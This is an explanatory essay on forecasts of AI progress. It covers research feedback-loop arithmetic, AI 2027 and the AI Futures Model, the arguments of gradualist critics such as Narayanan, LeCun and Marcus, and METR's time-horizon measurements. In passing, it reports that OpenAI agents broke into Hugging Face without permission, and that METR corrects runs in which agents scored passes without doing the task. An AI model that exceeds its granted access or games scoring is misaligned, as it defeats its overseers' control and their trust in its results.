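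To see why the dividing line is 1, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month. If the cumulative effort so far is 100 units and r is 2, efficiency doubles when effort reaches 141 units. Suppose the lab takes six months to do the additional 41 units. The next doubling takes 59 units, but the lab now works twice as fast and finishes in just over four months.

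If r is 0.8, efficiency doubles only when effort reaches 238 units. Suppose that also takes six months. The next doubling takes another 328 units, and even working twice as fast, the lab needs just over seven months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
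| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 20 months | 5 years | 12 years |

An observer therefore could not tell from the first six months whether an intelligence explosion or a long period of slow progress would follow, because both can begin the same way.

Within eight months, the AI Futures Project's central estimate moved from roughly the left-hand column of the table to roughly the right-hand one. *AI 2027* set r at 1.56 for some steps and 2.77 for others, so each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In December 2025, the group published a new model in which, with median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the last if only AI's skill at choosing experiments was improving. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

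The calculation thus already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find. The dispute is over how much harder they get. Cotra points out that a lab that speeds up also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The lab then needs a growing amount of AI labour just to maintain its new pace, unless computation grows faster too.

Computation is a harder problem for the theory, because all the copies of an AI researcher have to share the same chips for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment computation matter equally. If experiment computation stays fixed, the pace of software research rises with the square root of labour, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only ten times faster. In that case, the dividing line in the example above moves from 1 to 2, which means that doubling the research effort would have to quadruple software efficiency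 before the loop could accelerate by itself.

The *AI 2027* team replies that better researchers use computation more efficiently. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved on a wiki page titled *AI 2027*, about half of AI's growth since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithmic progress became ten times faster while computation stayed constant, overall progress would be five times faster. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up. Critics dispute whether extra labour can produce that speed-up without extra experiments.

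Lifland argues more convincingly that labs with vast amounts of AI labour can turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Over a few years, AI might also help design and make more chips. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and runs into more computing bottlenecks. He still thinks AI could produce a surge in machine learning like the one it produced in mathematics in October 2026, because the two fields are alike in many ways and AI companies are investing heavily in automating their own research.

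### From a story to a model

*AI 2027* is a detailed story with two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. In 2027, its fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to check. But so much detail makes the whole story very unlikely to come true. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in it.

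The numbers came from separate forecasts. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* set out a series of milestones, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher and beyond. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need alone and how much AI would speed them up. If people would need four years and AI made research eight times faster, the step would take six months. The forecasters said they had to rely on intuitive judgement because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

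The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence, but readers often thought it meant that superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The most likely year can come before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced these forecasts in December 2025, simulates a leading lab's computation, staff and software in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which speeds up experiments. The forecasters extended METR's task-length trend to the length at which they thought a lab could do without human programmers. They adjusted the trend for changes in computation and staff and for AI's help with research. In the second stage, AI matches the research taste of the best human researchers. In the third, AI does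 all the research, and the feedback loop either speeds up or dies out.

In the model, research taste is how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated that a lab's best researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as its median one. An AI with that taste would get about four times as much from the same chips as a median researcher could. Better taste can therefore compensate for the shortage of computation, and most of the fastest takeoffs in the model's simulations depend on it.

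It also addresses the objection that research is more than coding, by treating coding and taste as separate skills that AI acquires at different times. But taste is much harder to measure. The group estimated how fast it would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures, and taste may not follow the same pattern. More direct evidence arrived in August 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it did not cover judgements that take years to prove right or wrong.

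The forecasters admit that only some of the model's settings rest on data and that the others are guesses. They therefore run the simulation many times with different settings and count how many runs reach each milestone by a given date. This shows how uncertain the date is if the model has the right structure, but not whether the model leaves out anything important. Until August 2026, for example, a lab in the model could benefit from better algorithms without first spending time training a new AI with them. Correcting this made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

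### Later dates, then earlier ones

With median settings, the first version of the model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027, the date in the group's *AI 2027* forecast, to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it fully automates coding. The forecasters hadn't realised that their old forecast assumed software improvements never get harder to find. Roughly another year came from counting the computation that experiments use. The standard objections to the original calculation were therefore right, and they account for up to three years of the change.

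The model's estimate for the Automated Coder, the point at which a lab would rather lose its software engineers than its AI, was late 2030. Lifland moved that to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model, and left a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Although his timeline was fairly long, he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years and a 30% chance that it would follow within one.

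METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached a similar date with eight adjustable settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though the model doesn't require AI to automate coding completely or to have better research taste than any human. A large acceleration therefore doesn't depend on the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. However, both models assume that computation and algorithms keep improving at roughly recent rates.

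The group's dates began to move earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept up the fast recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from finishing three-year tasks 80% of the time to finishing one-year tasks at the same rate. That second change was a judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do, and it moved the date earlier independently of the trend.

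In August the forecasters added a method that depends less on such judgements. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

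The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4 in April. If the true figure in August was 1.1, Kokotajlo's other numbers would give late 2029 instead. He was still struck that three methods, based on uplift, task length and company revenue, gave him nearly the same answer. He had chosen the settings for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views. By then, the group also estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

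### The November 2026 forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that, by November 2026, AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. The group then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
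| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much extra uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

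Some of these dates may be too late, because several of the methods leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the work. Others may be too early, because staff could be overestimating how much AI helps them. The agreement among the dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most rely on information about one company, Anthropic, over about a year. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd separately extended Anthropic's automation figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but the AI Futures Project used the same figures.

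The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which before November had given less than a 4% chance to as much acceleration as its makers later inferred. That result could be chance, but it is also evidence that some of the model's assumptions are wrong. The AI Futures Project looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. Its forecasters based the date on only the model runs that matched the new evidence. This is reasonable if the model's structure is sound, but it would not remove a mistake common to all the runs.

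The remaining runs are also unusual. In the median run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the runs had been growing faster than that. The straight-line method, which gives a date between July and September, needs fewer assumptions of this kind.

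Predicting TED-AI before 2028 is a stronger claim than predicting a SAR in 2027. If a SAR arrives in September 2027, AI has only about three months to go from being the best AI researcher to matching top experts in law, medicine, engineering and nearly everything else. The group's model estimates only very roughly how research ability translates into general ability. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn, to "melt away relatively quickly" once research is automated.

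Patel allows more time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities. In February, Cotra had argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) that much of the disagreement about AI risk was now about what happens after AGI arrives. She suspected that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

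Erdil disagrees with an earlier step in Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support high confidence that the loop will keep going, so he put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men thought that even Erdil's odds were high enough for society to need a plan.

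## The view that change will be gradual

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI might start to speed up AI research. Other writers expect AI to change the world slowly enough for people to adjust. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is somewhat consistent with this view, since its forecast chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% only in 2047. But "gradual" can describe how AI's abilities grow, which kinds of work they extend to, or how quickly life outside the laboratory changes. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others.

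### A rising tide of ability

The largest study in favour of smooth progress is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It contrasts two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI gets somewhat better at almost everything each year.

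The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened 18,786 of them and kept the 63% for which it estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least a tenth, which removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic assignments of about 150 words for each task, with all the necessary information. The study gave each assignment to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with answers limited to 700 words.

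People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on what a manager would think of them. The raters didn't know that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched the average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The first version of the study, from April 2026, used about 17,000 ratings, and a July revision used more than 60,000, covering 6,648 tasks. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

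Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

Here p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, and T is the time the task would take a person, in minutes. The chance of success is 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. On METR's software and research tasks, the same kind of curve is four times as steep, so making a task ten times longer would lower the chance from 63% to 37%.

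Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways. That can't be the whole explanation, because computing and mathematical jobs in their own data have nearly the same gentle slope as the rest. The format of the test probably matters too. The average assignment in those jobs would take a person 20 hours, yet the models answered in a few hundred words, without opening a file, running any code or asking anyone a question. Most answers were well under the word limit, so the limit probably didn't hold the models back much. But writing an acceptable answer to a big question, which is what the test measures, is different from keeping a long project on track.

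The best models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, as expected if change is gradual. If the pace holds, AI will do most of these tasks adequately 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and better than the average worker 78% to 91% of the time. The April version projected that AI would do adequate work 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound, because computation and algorithms may not keep improving as they have.

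A rise this smooth can still be fast. The study finds that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in Bengio's slides. The doubling time is this short partly because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so lifting it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% far toward longer tasks. Over fifteen months, a 2.7-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 47, from an hour and a half to roughly 70 hours, even though the success rate on any particular task rose by only about ten percentage points. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about eleven months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates, and doubling times from two studies are hard to compare meaningfully unless the slopes are similar.

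The flat curve also makes high reliability look distant. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes during the study. The researchers wrote in April that widespread automation "may still be some distance away", especially where errors are costly (Fortune (2026)).

On this view, AI's abilities are growing fast across nearly all text-based work, but AI will not leap past people at a whole class of tasks within a year. Success rates ran from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments and workers have several years to prepare, but that workers will struggle to escape the change by moving to other text-based work.

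AI's effects could arrive more suddenly than its abilities. If an AI is right 90% of the time and nobody can tell which answers are wrong, an employer has to check them all, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. At 99%, the employer might stop checking, so a gradual rise in accuracy could abruptly change who does the job.

The study also does not address whether AI research will speed itself up. Its newest models date from August 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR inferred at Anthropic, and its projection assumes a constant pace, so it provides little evidence against an intelligence explosion.

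### From invention to everyday use

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. Their case for gradual change doesn't rest on how fast AI improves. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people and institutions take up over time, rather than something like a new species. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they compare it with electricity and the internet, which both transformed society.

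They distinguish AI methods from AI products and from the use people make of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates this with software. The large language model is a method, and a code editor built around one is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes later, when people change how they do things because software has become so cheap, for instance by having programs made for one person's needs. A benchmark score measures the method, and Narayanan warns that it doesn't show whether the product is useful.

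A company can offer a new model to millions of people overnight, but a hospital needs longer to start using it, because it has to test the system on its own patients, connect it to its records, train its staff and settle who is responsible when the system is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to trail ability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years.

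This history is some evidence for gradual change, but AI may not follow it. Electricity needed wires, generators and new buildings, whereas anyone with a phone can use AI, and AI can help with its own installation by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. But some delays don't depend on equipment, and even very capable software can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

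Narayanan and Kapoor also think that "human level" is a poor measure of AI. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI and a person using AI, rather than an unaided person. Exams that work well for people may also be poor tests of machines. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence that a person can practise law, because people who can pass it usually have other skills that lawyers need, but a model may have learned to pass without those skills.

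Comparing AI with people who use it is fair as long as the person adds something. In chess, a human partner once improved a strong program's play but now adds little or nothing. If the same happened in law or medicine, a person using AI would do no better than AI alone, and human level would matter after all. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) still expected the combination to do better, and called it "co-superintelligence".

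In this view, control matters more than intelligence. An AI's power to affect the world depends on which accounts it can use, how much money it can spend and whether anyone can stop it. A mediocre system with permission to send payments can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only draft them. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this distinction. Society therefore has some choice about the outcome, because people can limit AI's access even if they can't limit its knowledge.

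That argument is strong for systems that stay within their limits. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no permission to do so, and gained access through skill. Intelligence and power are different, but a system with enough intelligence can use it to gain power. Competition also pushes companies to grant agents access, since an agent that has to ask before every step is slower than a rival's that doesn't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for many kinds of defence, with less weight on any single safeguard. They consider society's ability to absorb and recover from harm the most neglected of these defences.

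That November essay, which announces a new research organisation, is the latest statement of the position. It calls advanced AI transformative and says that the speed of "human and organizational change", more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. It contrasts this view with what it calls technological determinism, the belief that a superintelligence would remove such limits.

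This argument is therefore only that the effects of AI will not be fast. It is compatible with rapid growth in ability, and includes no firm claim about which tasks AI will become able to do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not understand the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute it. The thesis has to be judged on evidence about how AI is used, and it would be hard to defend if hospitals, courts and banks handed important decisions to AI within a few years of AI becoming able to make them.

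The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, but better, which would leave no jobs. He sees no reason to expect a limit, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. He may be right about the eventual outcome. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly arguing about how soon change will come, and his argument does little to settle that, because a machine that could do every job in 2030 might still not be doing most of them in 2040.

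### What language models may be missing

LeCun thinks that training a system to predict the next word, which is how the leading chatbots began, cannot give it a dependable grasp of the physical world. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that he blames this on a lack of reliable understanding of cause and effect.

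According to a Chinese account of the event, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he also thinks AI does so well at mathematics and code because their sequences are predictable enough for predicting the next item to work. Most of what happens in the real world is much less predictable. A video of a street contains thousands of details, such as the movement of each leaf, that no one could forecast and that don't matter to a driver.

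LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a particular action. The machine can then use the model to compare several sequences of actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. It turns what it observes into a compressed summary and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as moving leaves.

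LeCun's favourite comparison is with a teenager, who learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because the teenager has also spent sixteen years watching things move. LeCun is making a similar point, that someone who already has a model of the physical world needs very little practice to learn a new skill, while today's AI needs a great deal.

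Like his opponents, LeCun has money at stake. By April, AMI Labs had raised more than $1 billion to pursue his alternative, according to Brown University (2026).

Some of his more specific claims have failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. He also argued that errors would compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 debate he took part in as a source of this view, but their results don't fit it. If errors simply compounded, a 60% success rate on a task would drop to 0.6% on one ten times as long. They found a fall of about seven percentage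 points. Their assignments may involve few steps that depend on each other, which would make them a poor test of the argument. But METR's tasks do involve such steps, and AI has kept completing longer ones. The calculation leaves out that models can often notice a mistake and go back.

In July he said that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensors (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). That is too strong for ordinary pictures, since models correctly answered most of the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though they were relatively weak on them, as he would expect.

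LeCun's claims about robots and cars have held up better. Nobody sells a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and do whatever chore its owner asks for. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have approved. Neither fact proves that language models are a dead end, since developers may overcome these limits by adding cameras, robot data and more training to their existing systems. If a future system combines a language model with something like LeCun's world model, both sides could claim to have been right, LeCun because the world model was essential and his critics because it took only a few years to add.

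LeCun accepts that AI is advancing quickly in some fields. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) reports him as saying that AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. He denies that current methods can extend this rapid progress to all tasks. He also says that an AI with superhuman powers could not appear suddenly, because AI develops gradually across many fields.

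### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at applying exact rules consistently. He thinks they need to be joined to symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator or a proof checker does. Belle and Marcus make this case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, arguing against the idea that scale alone is enough.

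The strongest challenge to his argument came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but listed reasons not to generalise from it. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work over months, and Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, could verify every step. The work could also draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean's language, and Marcus argued that medicine and business have nothing equivalent. He compared the result to the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov by Deep Blue, a chess computer that turned out to have few uses beyond chess.

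The Deep Blue comparison is the weakest part of Marcus's argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers legal questions. His point about Lean is stronger. A proof checker gives fast, certain feedback, so a model can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the bad ones. Most work offers no such feedback, and whether skill gained this way spreads to other work is an open empirical question. Marcus (2026) had raised the same question in October about an earlier set of OpenAI results, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He thought those results might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever".

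He had written something very different three years earlier. In *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples that still got multiplications wrong. He wrote in the subtitle that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication", however much data they are given. Nobody can measure true understanding, so no result could refute that claim. But readers who took it to mean that systems built on language models would stay bad at mathematics were badly misled. Marcus can fairly reply that the recent proofs combine a neural network with a symbolic checker, the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. If so, he was right about the method but underestimated how soon it would produce these results.

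Marcus's short-range forecasts have done better, at least by his own count. At the end of 2025, he judged sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for that year correct, including one that AI agents would not become reliable. Predictions like that are open to interpretation. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes a general slowdown hard to defend. But it doesn't contradict the narrower claim that making models larger brings diminishing returns, because many recent gains haven't come from larger models.

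Marcus made a clearer forecast, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. With under a month of 2026 left, he looks correct about that year on any demanding definition of AGI. His forecast for 2027 conflicts directly with the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, so one of the two forecasts will look weaker by the end of 2027.

Marcus's most durable complaint is that AI is unreliable. He wrote in November that it still isn't trustworthy enough for many uses. The five-minute limit at 80% success in the MIT data also suggests this, though only for models up to August 2025. Because he doubts scaling, Marcus comes closer than anyone else discussed here to denying that AI's abilities are growing fast. By late 2026 he mainly claimed that the growth is concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answer.

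### Why the labs may be an exception

Most of the obstacles to adoption are weak inside an AI lab. A company that trains a better model can give it to its own researchers the same day. No customer has to be persuaded, the staff know the model's faults better than outsiders do, and the work already consists of text, code and numbers. A new method may take decades to reach everyday use in a hospital, but in an AI lab it can take a week. If AI speeds up AI research, the systems inside a few companies could far surpass human experts while most offices work much as they did before.

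Narayanan largely accepts this. He told the July conference that his framework is right "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, and that people should take the possibility seriously. He denies that any milestone inside a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo could be right about which AI systems exist in 2028 even if Narayanan is right about most people's jobs that year. Slow adoption would be less reassuring about accidents and misuse, since a dangerous system can do harm before any hospital or bank has bought it.

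LeCun's position has a similar gap. He exempts mathematics and software from his criticism, and those are a large part of AI research. A lab might therefore automate most of its research using abilities he agrees AI has, then use the automated researchers to develop the world models he thinks are missing. Marcus's doubts apply more directly to automated research. A computer can check whether an experiment improved a score, but it can't so easily check whether the experiment was worth running, and an unreliable researcher wastes computing time.

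Slow change in the rest of the economy can still slow a lab down. The lab depends on that economy for chips, power stations and investment, and sales to customers help pay for its computation. If customers adopt AI slowly, the lab will be able to afford less computation. This limit matters most if the returns to research are too low for the feedback loop to keep accelerating by itself, because the lab would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply more chips.

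## How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI is likely to complete. Bengio's five-year estimate, the AI Futures Project's models and the MIT study of office tasks all draw on it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and the chart of its growth since 2019 regularly appears in online arguments about AI.

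### Timing people, then machines

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, because benchmark scores mean little outside the test. An employer can't tell from a score of 57% what work an AI could do. METR's announcement under the same title (2025) explains that they chose length because AI agents often had the skill and knowledge for each step of a job but failed to complete many steps in sequence.

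Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest are simple ones, such as looking up a fact, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A batch of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

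METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that a task usually gets about four human attempts. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded.

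METR then connects the AI to software that lets it use tools and work in steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score without really doing the task, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. A computer finds the α and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. At p = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

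OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example because two points on its curve are public. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall from ln 4, or 1.39, to zero. The slope β is therefore 1.39 / 2.45 = 0.565, and α is 0.565 × log2(137) = 4.01. Together, α and β give a predicted success rate for a task of any length.

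| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few flawed tasks would distort the result.

An AI with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI repeated a task, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so expected if only the task's length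 and luck mattered. Some tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than how long they take people, and trying again often doesn't help.

### From minutes to a working week

In the March 2025 data, the horizon of the leading AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares doubling times on the two suites.

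| AIs included | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row matches partly because METR didn't retest the three oldest models and kept their old estimates. The most quoted doubling time from the new suite is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Some of the drop from seven months comes from starting the trend later, since the original suite also gives a shorter doubling time for recent models. But the drop from 165 to 131 days comes mostly from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. These changes make the trend steeper, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

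*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January results, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

The larger suite soon stopped being hard enough. In February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it puts at roughly 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is 16 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. It is therefore hard to tell from this measurement whether the model was on trend or well ahead of it.

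The interval is so wide because METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if the AI fails many tasks. Once the AI completes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a few hard ones, or on extending the curve past all the tasks in the suite. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

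METR published results from a new suite of tasks on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that leading AIs such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI still fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement.

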